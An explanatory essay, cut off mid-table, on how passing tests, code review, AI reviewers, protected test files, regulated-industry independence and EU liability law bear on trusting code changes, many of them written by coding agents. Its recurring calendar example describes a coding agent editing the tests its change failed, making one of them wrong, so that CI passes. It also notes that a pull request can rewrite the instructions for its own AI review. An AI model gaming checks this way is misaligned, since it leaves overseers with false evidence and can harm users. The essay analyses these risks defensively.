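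The underlying fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. This caused no problems until July, when one of the newly released rules required the missing value. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value, accessed memory past the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

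Several checks could have found the mismatch:

| Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the new rule type | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | It used a rule written to match any value |
| Earlier releases to customers | Their rules also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Automated validation of the July rules | The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values |

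A *wildcard* matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the value. The tests specified something for all 21 fields but did not exercise the last one. Rerunning the same 12 cases, or having more successful releases with the same wildcard, could not have exposed the fault.

The validator failed for a different reason. It checked each rules file against the written definition, which gave the number as 21. The rules matched the definition, so they passed, but the definition did not match the sensor. A validator that took the number from the sensor's code would have rejected the July rules.

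CrowdStrike had tested the sensor with earlier rules and validated the new rules without running them in the sensor. As with the shop's two changes, each part had passed its own checks, but nobody had tested them together. Calling the rules data makes little difference here, because they determined which values the sensor would try to read. A test that ran the new rules in a real sensor would probably have crashed and exposed the fault.

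CrowdStrike also sent the rules out without a staged release, in which a company updates a small group of computers first and checks for problems before updating the rest. If the first stage had covered one computer in a thousand, the rules might have crashed about 8,500 machines instead of 8.5 million, provided somebody stopped the release in time. After the outage, CrowdStrike added staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive new rules. It also made the interpreter check the length of the list, corrected the number of values, wrote non-wildcard tests for every field, and began testing every new set of rules before release.

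## What approval to merge adds

Many teams merge a pull request only after someone approves it, even when every required check has passed. An approval records who agreed to the change, but not what they checked, unless they add a comment.

### Four judgments in one approval

A reviewer who approves a change may be making up to four judgments, and tests help with some more than others:

| Judgment | What tests can contribute |
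|---|---|
| The code does what was asked | Evidence about the requested behaviour that the tests check |
| It breaks nothing else | Evidence about older behaviour that existing tests check |
| People will be able to maintain it | Very little, although other tools can check formatting and some rules of style |
| Somebody accepts the remaining risk | Information about the size of the risk, but not the decision |

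Approval to merge depends on more than whether the code is correct. A reviewer might reject a leap-year function that looks up each year in a table of 400 stored answers, even if it is right for every year, because the calendar rule fits on one line. A team might also knowingly approve `y % 4 == 0`, which wrongly makes 2100 a leap year, because its booking system handles only dates up to 2099.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2 percent said their own reasoning through the critical cases would be sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written ones. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes, and unclear ownership was a more common reason to pause a review (29.3 percent against 14.6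 percent). These answers are self-reported and may differ from how respondents review on a busy day.

Approving a merge includes taking ownership of the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer's name adds legitimacy to a decision without reducing its risk if the reviewer can't see the relevant evidence or stop the change. The reviewer then takes the blame despite having the least control. Code review can avoid this because reviewers can read the exact change, run the tests and delay the merge, but only if they have time.

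### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the people who run open-source projects would merge AI-written patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and said whether they would accept each one or request changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI model had written each pull request.

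The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had once merged. They accepted only 68 percent of them, although they rated about 85 percent as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready. Many of the rejections were therefore probably about details on which competent maintainers could disagree.

METR used the 68 percent as a baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, 60 of its patches pass the tests and the maintainers accept 34. The raw merge rate is 34 percent, and the adjusted rate is 34/0.68, or 50 percent. The test score stays at 60 percent because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjustment reduces the gap between the two scores from 26 percentage points to 10.

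In the real data, the merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, about 58 percent of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23 percent of all attempts, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result as maintainers not merging roughly half of the patches that pass.

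The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down acceptable AI patches as often as they turned down the human ones. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so its true value could easily be between about 55 and 80 percent, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 43 and 62 percent. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the larger gap there comes from the project's standards or the reviewer's.

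For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

| Reason | Meaning | Evidence of wrong behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not resolve the issue, or has bugs | yes |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something unrelated | yes |
| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards, for example | no |
| Other | The maintainer did not record a reason | unknown |

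A patch rejected for its quality may still behave correctly, so the study does not show that half of the passing patches were wrong. The maintainers did judge some to be wrong, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Wang and colleagues, looking only at behaviour, estimated the share of wrong patches on the same benchmark at 11 to 31 percent.

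The reviews were less realistic than ordinary ones. The maintainers had no CI, because METR had restored each project to an old state where CI no longer worked. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to overlook missing tests. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human author can usually respond to a reviewer's objections and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

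METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked 31 failing patches for 27 problems, it found only one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, but only among problems that a model had often failed.

### What reviewers comment on

Most issues that people raise in code review concern maintainability, according to earlier research that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) summarise in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. To collect known bugs, they sampled 8,639 review discussions from popular open-source projects, after removing very short comments, bot comments and other unsuitable material. An AI model then discarded discussions of style, naming, tests and restructuring, along with concerns that the code's author had answered or declined. That left 865 bugs, about one for every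 ten discussions, which gives a rough estimate of the share of discussions about function. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the discarded discussions raised a possible bug that turned out not to be one.

A long discussion before approval may have had little to do with whether the code works. Reviewers can still find functional faults without writing much, but the number of comments doesn't show how carefully they looked for them.

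Test files get even less attention. The person who reviews a test is often the only one who could notice that it expects true for 1900, since CI will report a pass. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied six large projects, including the data library Pandas and the editor VSCode. Reviewers in these projects talked more about superficial improvements to test code, and less about defects, than reviewers in an older study of another platform. After the projects adopted GitHub Actions, discussion of test files fell sharply, and the median number of comments on these files in pull requests that involved tests dropped to zero.

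### Whether a passing build makes reviewers less careful

The decline in Sun's data could mean that reviewers trust a green mark too much. It could also mean that CI now catches problems reviewers used to point out, or that the projects changed in some other way at the same time. Other studies of existing projects have the same difficulty:

- *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) cites one study in which pull requests with passing builds had 1.5 times the chance of being merged, and another in which discussion fell after projects adopted CI. The number of changes that authors made during review stayed about the same.
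- *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) found that whether a pull request had any comments accounted for 25 percent of the explained variation in merge decisions without CI, but only 10 percent with it.
- *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found more review activity on changes whose builds had passed. Reviewers may simply wait for a pass before they start reading.

A direct experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty change and show a passing build to only one group. The closest experiments vary other things, such as reading order in *Test-Driven Code Review*, in which 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews. Those who read the tests before the code found the same proportion of defects in the code and more in the tests, but fewer maintainability problems in the code. This suggests that reviewers have limited attention and that reading order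 affects where they direct it.

Two other experiments varied what reviewers believed about who wrote the code. In one, by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI model. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In the other, the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, although some said they reviewed it like any other code, so reviewers' accounts of their own care are not entirely reliable. It is still an open question whether seeing that the tests passed makes reviewers miss more faults.

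### Twice as many pull requests

A reviewer's care also depends on how much there is to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The paper attributes only part of this increase to the AI tools, a rise of about 1.5 times, after comparing each developer's output before and after adoption and allowing for changes across the company.

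The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

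The share of silent approvals stayed the same, but the typical reviewer gave about twice as many because there were so many more pull requests. The number of reviews per reviewer that included comments hardly changed. Some open-source projects review even less. In the sample that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests written by a person with an AI model had no explicit review.

At He's company, neither the merge rate nor the revert rate showed a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and so did the share of pull requests that were *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble). The merge rate is weak evidence of correctness because the company had changed how it reviewed code, and a more lenient reviewer merges more pull requests whether or not they are correct.

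The revert rate is better evidence because it depends on what happens after the merge, but it counts only faults that somebody notices, traces to a particular change and decides to undo. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and the team reverts half of them, giving a revert rate of 1 percent. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 40 but the team reverts only a quarter of them, the rate is still 1 percent. The team might revert a smaller share because fewer people have read the code, for example, or because developers find it quicker to ask an AI model for a repair than to undo the change. Some faults also take years to appear. A team would not revert the leap-year check `y % 4 == 0` until somebody used it for 2100, which is not a leap year.

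He and colleagues add that reverts become a smaller share of all pull requests when other pull requests increase. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer's reverts had grown 1.4 times, all pull requests 1.8 times, and bug fixes 2.6 times. Without access to the company's issue reports, they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which counts somewhat against new faults as the explanation.

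Even if the share of faulty changes did stay the same, 3.1 times as many changes would add 3.1 times as many faults to the code each month.

### Approval by an AI reviewer

Researchers measure how well AI reviewers find faults by giving them old pull requests with known problems and checking whether the reviewers' comments mention those problems. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses issues that human reviewers raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced SWE-bench bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench from 1,000 bugs in open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and users or developers had reported the other half afterwards.

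| Benchmark | Known problems | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues raised by human reviewers | about 40% |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Bugs behind SWE-bench issues | about 33% |
| CRBugBench | Bugs caught before the merge | 79.6% |
| CRBugBench | Bugs found after the merge | 64.2% |

The last three rows give results for the best systems. Part of the difference between benchmarks comes from the models and tools. CR-Bench-v2 tested models such as GPT-5.2, which reviewed the changed lines in one step or criticised and revised their own reviews. The best reviewer in CRBugBench was Claude Opus 5, which could search the whole project. CRBugBench counted a bug as found if it was among the reviewer's top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7 percent across the two kinds of bug, compared with 71.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.

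The 64.2 percent is the most relevant figure for a team that already has human reviewers, because these bugs got past human review. It may be too high for code the model has not seen. The projects are public and some of the changes date from 2015, so the model may have seen the later fixes in training. On 800 similar tasks from one large company's private code, results were up to 25.5 percent worse. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, but that difference accounted for only a fifth of the drop.

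#### False alarms

An AI reviewer that objects to everything would find every bug. To know how far to trust a reviewer's approval, a team therefore also needs to know how often it objects to correct code. The benchmarks provide much less evidence about that. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request. The researchers checked whether any of them described the known bug, but not whether the others were right.

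AI judges in CR-Bench-v2 rated 78 percent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the known bugs. A reviewer can evidently make sensible comments about a change and still miss its bugs. The judges also disagreed about how many comments were useful, so the benchmark's usefulness percentages are better for comparing reviewers than as exact rates. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which describes the benchmark's first version, reports that reviewers designed to find every problem could make so many spurious comments that the real problems were hard to spot.

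Suppose 100 changes pass the tests and 90 of them are correct. An AI reviewer objects to 6 of the 10 wrong changes and 18 of the 90 correct ones. It approves the other 76, of which 72 are correct, so its approval raises the probability that a change is correct from 90 to about 95 percent. But 18 of its 24 objections are mistaken, which gives developers a good reason to ignore them. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what to merge.

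#### A new judgment or a repeated one

An AI reviewer that has learned the calendar rule can notice the missing century exception even though no test covers 1900. It does this mainly by reading the code rather than testing it again. In CRBugBench, agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, and Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7 percent of its steps.

Inaccurate code comments or pull request descriptions misled some reviewing agents. A coding agent that writes both the code and the description can therefore pass a misunderstanding on to the reviewer, even if the reviewer is a different model. A reviewer built on the same model may also share the author's mistakes without being misled by the description, just as tests written by that model can. The benchmarks can't show how often this happens, because they consist largely of older bugs, most of them probably written by people.

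People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. After allowing for other differences between the bugs, Yang, He and colleagues found that people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems and agents at catching severe bugs. They calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs, which is the half that people caught before the merge plus 64.2 percent of the other half. This figure excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, and it depends on people reviewing just as carefully when they know an AI model has already looked.

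Google tested something close to that assumption in July 2023, when it gave about half its developers a tool that comments automatically on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in the time people spent on reviews or in the number of exchanges between author and reviewer. But the tool was not presented as a check for correctness, so reviewers had little reason to rely on it for that. An AI reviewer that recommends a decision may have more influence. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants saw AI reviews with different amounts of explanation, and the amount significantly changed how often they agreed with the recommendation. A person who approves a change after reading such a review may not have judged the change independently.

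Late in He's study, the company began merging some pull requests with an AI review and automatic approval. Nobody decides whether to accept the risk of each of these changes. Whoever wrote the approval rule accepted that risk in advance for every change it covers.

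## Rules for who may write, change and approve the checks

With an approval rule, a team decides in advance what evidence it will accept. That is safe only if whoever writes a change can't also rewrite the evidence, which coding agents can often do.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows a 29 February in 2100. The program identifies leap years with `y % 4 == 0` and has four tests, for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A developer passes the report to a coding agent, which concludes that century years are never leap years and changes the line to `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0`. Two tests now fail, so the agent edits them and opens a pull request with every check passing.

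| Year | Expected answer before | Expected answer after the edit | The calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | true | false | false |
| 2000 | true | false | true |

The first edit fixes a faulty test, but the second introduces an error into a test that was correct. The new function is wrong for one year in every 400, down from three, but that year is 2000, so the program now rejects the birthday of anyone born on 29 February 2000. The change still passes CI, just as a correct one would.

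Teams have several rules for such cases. Each rule supports part of the argument that code is correct because it passes its tests, but would catch this mistake only under certain conditions.

| Rule | What it mainly supports | It catches the mistake about 2000 if |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the acceptance criteria before coding | The expected answers are right | the criteria give an answer for 2000 |
| Require separate approval for edits to tests and CI files | The intended checks ran, with the right answers | the approver looks at a calendar |
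| Let another party keep held-out checks | Code and checks do not share a mistake | one of the checks covers a year like 2000 |
| Require approval from someone who neither wrote nor requested the change | Code and checks do not share a mistake | the reviewer knows the whole rule |
| Scale the review to the possible harm | The checks would have exposed a serious fault | the team treats date handling as risky |

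### Criteria fixed before the code

*Acceptance criteria* are the conditions that a change must meet. If the developer had written down that 2000 and 2400 are leap years but 1900 and 2100 are not, the agent's edit for 2000 would have contradicted the instructions. Wu and colleagues note that an assertion revised to suit a patch is different evidence from one set before the patch existed, and they want researchers to record such revisions. They also recommend recording, before work begins, the code version, the issue text, the available tests and any outside information the author may use.

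The text of an issue is often a poor substitute for criteria. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite in which 10 percent of the descriptions lacked information the solver needed, such as a required name. The user who complained about 2100 had no reason to mention 2000, and a developer who turned the complaint directly into criteria would have left out 2000 too.

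The main drawback is that somebody has to work out the answers before seeing any code, when some of the questions have not yet come up. Forbidding later changes to the tests would also preserve errors such as the old test for 1900. A team can allow changes but ask for a reason that comes from the specification, so the fact that the new code returns false would not be enough.

### Tests and CI files that need separate approval

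GitHub can require a named team to approve changes to particular files before anyone merges them. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two security team reviews for changes to login code. The rule adds enforcement to an older feature, the CODEOWNERS file, which lists who is responsible for which files so that GitHub can request their reviews. The rule can also cover workflow files, which define what CI runs. An illustration in GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) shows it requiring two approvals for changes to these files.

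An organisation can also keep the workflow out of the pull request. On GitHub's plan for large companies, administrators can require a workflow from a fixed branch or a specific commit. An agent that edits the workflow in its own branch then doesn't change the required check. The workflow may still run tests from the agent's branch, however, so the agent could affect the result by editing those tests unless the team protects them too.

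These rules slow down legitimate work, since any change in what the software should do also requires changing some tests. They can also do harm if the team protects a wrong test and gives the agent no way to challenge it. For example, the old test for 1900 wrongly expects a leap year, so code that follows the full calendar rule fails it. An agent that has to make all the tests pass but may not change this one could add an exception that makes 1900 a leap year. Agents therefore need a way to propose changes to protected tests, and somebody has to answer the proposals.

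The protection also depends on which files the rule covers. A rule for a folder called "tests" misses any file elsewhere that affects the tests. For example, the Python testing tool pytest reads configuration files that can make it skip tests, and one of these is often in the project's top folder. Requiring approval also does not ensure that the approver checks the answer, a weakness given how rarely reviewers comment on test files.

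### Checks that another party keeps

Secret tests are not really held out if CI posts their results on the pull request, where the agent reads them and tries again. The results have to go to someone else, after the agent has finished.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that gives an idea of how much such tests catch. Two AI models wrote patches for 449 tasks. The researchers first ran tests that an AI system had generated from the issues, then ran the benchmark's withheld tests on the patches that had passed.

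| Model | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patches | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o, first patches | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (36%) |

After revising their patches against the generated tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each had 22 more patches that passed those tests. The number that also passed the withheld tests rose by only 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9 for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and some of the withheld tests may have been unfair, but a team that relied on the generated tests alone would have counted all 44 additional patches as successes.

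Somebody has to write the held-out checks and keep them up to date, and each one can reject good work. Wu and colleagues report on automatic filters for patches from ten repair tools. Without a filter, the tool's first choice was correct in 176 cases. One filter reduced that number to 127, while another raised it to 185. The first filter also rejected many wrong patches, so a team that counted only those would have thought it a success. The checks can also repeat the agent's misunderstanding if the same model wrote them from the same incomplete report.

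### Who may approve an agent's change

GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. When a coding agent is the author, however, the person who gave it the task could approve the result without anyone else reviewing it. GitHub prevents this for its own agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an approval from the person who requested the work does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve.

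GitHub also prevents the agent from approving a pull request, merging it or marking it as ready for review. If an automation starts the agent on a schedule, the person who created the automation counts as the requester. In the calendar example, the developer who passed on the complaint could not approve the change. A developer working alone cannot satisfy the rule, and in a team of two, each developer has to approve everything the other requests.

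By default, CI does not run on changes made by GitHub's Copilot coding agent until someone with permission to edit the project has reviewed them and approved the run. This protects the passwords and other secrets that a workflow may have access to, but it also delays the agent from learning whether its tests pass. GitHub therefore introduced a setting that removes this step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026), but warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the project or reach its secrets.

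#### When the approver is also an AI

A required second reviewer is no longer always a person. Since September 2026, Copilot's code reviewer has been able to give approvals that count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent.

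According to GitHub's documentation, a person must review and merge the agent's draft pull requests. But before the agent finishes, it gets a "second opinion" from Copilot's reviewer and tries to fix the problems raised. A favourable assessment of the finished pull request from that same reviewer would therefore be weaker evidence than one from a reviewer whose comments the agent had never seen.

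Projects can also use files such as AGENTS.md and REVIEW.md to tell Copilot what to look for in a review. GitHub notes that Copilot reads these files from the branch under review, which lets people try out new instructions before merging them. But it also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review, for example by stating that century years are never leap years. A team that lets Copilot approve changes should protect these files as carefully as its tests.

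Finally, a rejection has to be able to stop a change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate, which can block it. Copilot's reviews are advisory by default because they are only comments. If Copilot pointed out the mistake about 2000, the team could still merge. Even a binding review is weak if the change's author can dismiss it, so GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) lets administrators name who may dismiss reviews.

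### Review in proportion to the harm

Applying every rule to every change would take more time than most teams have. The code editor Cursor offers agents that approve a pull request if it meets the team's criteria and otherwise assign it to a reviewer. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026), the agents use written policies, AI reviewers' findings and risk thresholds, and do not replace a full review.

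GitHub sells AI review at three levels of thoroughness. It published these figures in November 2026, in a post that Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces:

| Level | Share of real issues found | Share of comments that were right | Average cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | 69% | $0.27 | 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 61% | 75% | $1.50 | 4 minutes |
| Max | 67% | 73% | $9.27 | 12 minutes |

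Suppose one pull request in 20 contains a bug. Choosing Max instead of Lite finds one more bug in every 200 pull requests and costs $9 more per pull request, or $1,800 per extra bug. That is cheap for a program that controls a pump but expensive for one that displays holiday photos. The true cost is probably higher, because GitHub's figures leave out bugs that no person or AI agent found. GitHub also tested Max only on pull requests from GitHub and Microsoft, so the comparison with the other levels is rough.

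Max combines eight reviewers from three models. GitHub explains the principle with a reviewer that has a 60 percent chance of finding a given bug. Three independent runs would find it 94 percent of the time. Eight such runs would miss it less than once in a thousand, yet Max misses a third of the known issues. The 60 percent is only an illustration, and Max discards some findings to avoid false alarms, but the reviewers clearly miss many of the same bugs.

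Scaling review to harm fails when somebody misjudges the harm. The calendar change is one line long and fixes a date 74 years away, so both a person and a program might classify it as trivial. CrowdStrike's rules in July 2024 were "configuration data", and they stopped millions of computers. It is safer to classify a change by what depends on the code than by the size of the edit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that an agent should gain authority one step at a time within one class of action. A good record of correcting documentation would then give an agent no authority to change how the program handles dates.

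### What regulated industries require

Industries in which software can kill people have had rules about independent checking for decades. In aviation, DO-178C sets objectives according to the worst effect that a failure could have, and requires developers to meet some of them "with independence":

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
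| B | hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | major | 62 | 5 |
| D | minor | 26 | 2 |

Verification is independent when somebody other than an item's developer checks it, although a tool may do equivalent work. Testing meets only some of the objectives, and others require reviews of the requirements, design and code. Testers derive their cases from the requirements and then use coverage to look for gaps, so the expected answer for the year 2000 would have to come from a written calendar rule. A tool that takes over a check must itself be qualified unless somebody verifies its output, so an airline supplier could not simply give the independent role to an AI reviewer.

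For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) advises that testing alone is usually not enough to establish that software is fit for its intended use. It describes self-validation as extremely difficult and prefers an independent evaluation, especially for high-risk software. A firm that cannot afford an outside evaluator can use its own staff, provided they did not work on the design. The agency's 2025 guidance on computer software assurance instead covers software that manufacturers use in production and quality control. It expects more rigorous, documented testing where a failure might endanger patients and allows informal testing elsewhere.

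IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems in industry, bases how independent the safety assessor must be on the *safety integrity level*, which runs from 1 to 4. An independent person is sufficient at level 1, while level 4 requires an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the degree of independence required depends on factors such as how complex and new the design is.

The calendar change as it stands would not meet the stricter levels of any of these documents, because the agent supplied both the code and the answer that the code had to match. It is harder to establish how many faults independence between code and checks prevents. As Littlewood complained about development processes, few data connect a particular process with the reliability of the resulting software.

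### What a passing result does in a liability case

Outside these industries, the law mostly applies after someone has been harmed. The main new law in Europe is the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive covers cloud services but not bare source code. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

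Suppose an app uses the agent's calendar function to work out a drug dose from the patient's age. The app rejects the birth date 29 February 2000, falls back on a default age and recommends too high a dose. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient does not have to prove that anybody was careless, so the company's passing tests would not defeat the claim just by showing that it took care.

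Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A hotel that loses bookings because of the same function has no claim.

Test results matter more as evidence in court. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose its relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. That could include test logs, review comments and the record of the agent's session. In this case, the record would show that the agent changed the expected answer for 2000 after its code had failed the original test. If a company fails to disclose such evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

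The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, its causal link to the damage, or both, provided the patient shows that what remains to be proved is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. A passing test helps the company if it covers the behaviour in dispute and someone other than the code's author can vouch for the expected answer, while a general count of passing tests would help much less.

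Two defences against liability offer little to a company that has tested its software. A company can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the software is still under its control, which includes being able to supply updates. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That standard is objective, so the company's own test results are irrelevant. The defence would not cover a leap-year error, for example, because the rule for century years has been known since 1582.

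Fixing the function and adding a test for 2000 would not by itself be an admission that the earlier version was defective. The European Parliament and Council provided that a version is not defective just because a better one came later.

The national laws that put the Directive into effect differ. In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for the defence side, counted three member states that had finished their laws and twelve that had drafts. Finland does not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for difficult cases, which could make it easier to invoke. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

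Matheson, an Irish law firm, advises companies to keep evidence about safety and decisions retrievable. Patients have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue generally expires after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. CI services often delete their logs after a few months, so a company that keeps the default settings may have a passing result but no logs to explain it.

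### Whether anybody needs to read the code

Most of these rules depend on a person looking at the change. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, rejected human review in 2026 with what it calls a "software factory", in which agents write the code and nobody reads it. The company instead relies on scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do, and it withholds them from those agents.

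The best argument for this arrangement is that reading code is no longer a serious check in many places. Half of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied received a human approval without a comment, and GitHub gives the volume of AI-written code as its reason for offering AI review. A scenario tests what the program does. The team can run it again on every version, and a persuasive description from the agent cannot change the result. The experiment with generated and withheld tests partly supports this view, because the withheld tests rejected between a fifth and a third of the patches that had looked finished.

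Supporters of human review can reply that scenarios cover only what somebody thought of. A person who reads `y % 100 != 0` may remember that 2000 was a leap year even if no scenario mentions it, and may notice a security hole in a feature that works. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the patches that had passed withheld tests. Many of those rejections concerned style, which matters less if only agents will read the code, but some of the rejected patches did not work.

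Their other argument is that a person should be responsible for the code. John Callery-Coyne of the software company ReflexAI said in IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* that AI-written code needs human ownership as well as strong automated tests and monitoring. Spiros Xanthos of Resolve AI said in the same article that much of the information a model needs is in the running system and not in the code. That is a good reason to keep experienced engineers involved but a weaker reason to have them read code, because someone reading a pull request doesn't see the running system either.

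Without reading the code, someone could take responsibility for StrongDM's scenarios, decide which risks they must cover and have the power to stop a release. The critics are right that somebody must take on that role. Whether that person must also read every change depends on how many faults reading would catch that the scenarios miss. The way to measure this would be to send the same changes through both processes and count the faults that reach users. StrongDM's case rests mainly on its own experience.

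#### Amazon's outages

Amazon's outages in 2026 became a popular but poor example in this dispute. According to IT Brew, the Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about several outages. The note's list of contributing factors included the use of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The press also reported that Amazon would have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

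An Amazon spokesperson told IT Brew that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, was not affected. The note and the reply can both be accurate. For example, an engineer who follows bad advice from an AI tool can cause an AI-related outage without using any AI-written code. Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of AI, but the published details do not contradict its account.

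According to Amazon, a rule about AI-assisted changes would have applied to at most one of the outages. Such a rule also depends on engineers reporting how they used AI. Requiring senior sign-off on any change that could take down an important service would cover the other outages too, without anyone having to find out who or what wrote the code.

### A record of the evidence

Whichever rules a team adopts, someone may later need to know why it accepted a change. Wu and colleagues propose a five-part record, designed for judging patches in automated repair research. The second column shows what the record would contain for the calendar change.

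| Part of the record | Entry for the pull request |
|---|---|
| Where the tests came from and who could see them | The agent saw all four tests. It changed the answers for 1900 and 2000 after its code had failed them. There were no held-out tests. |
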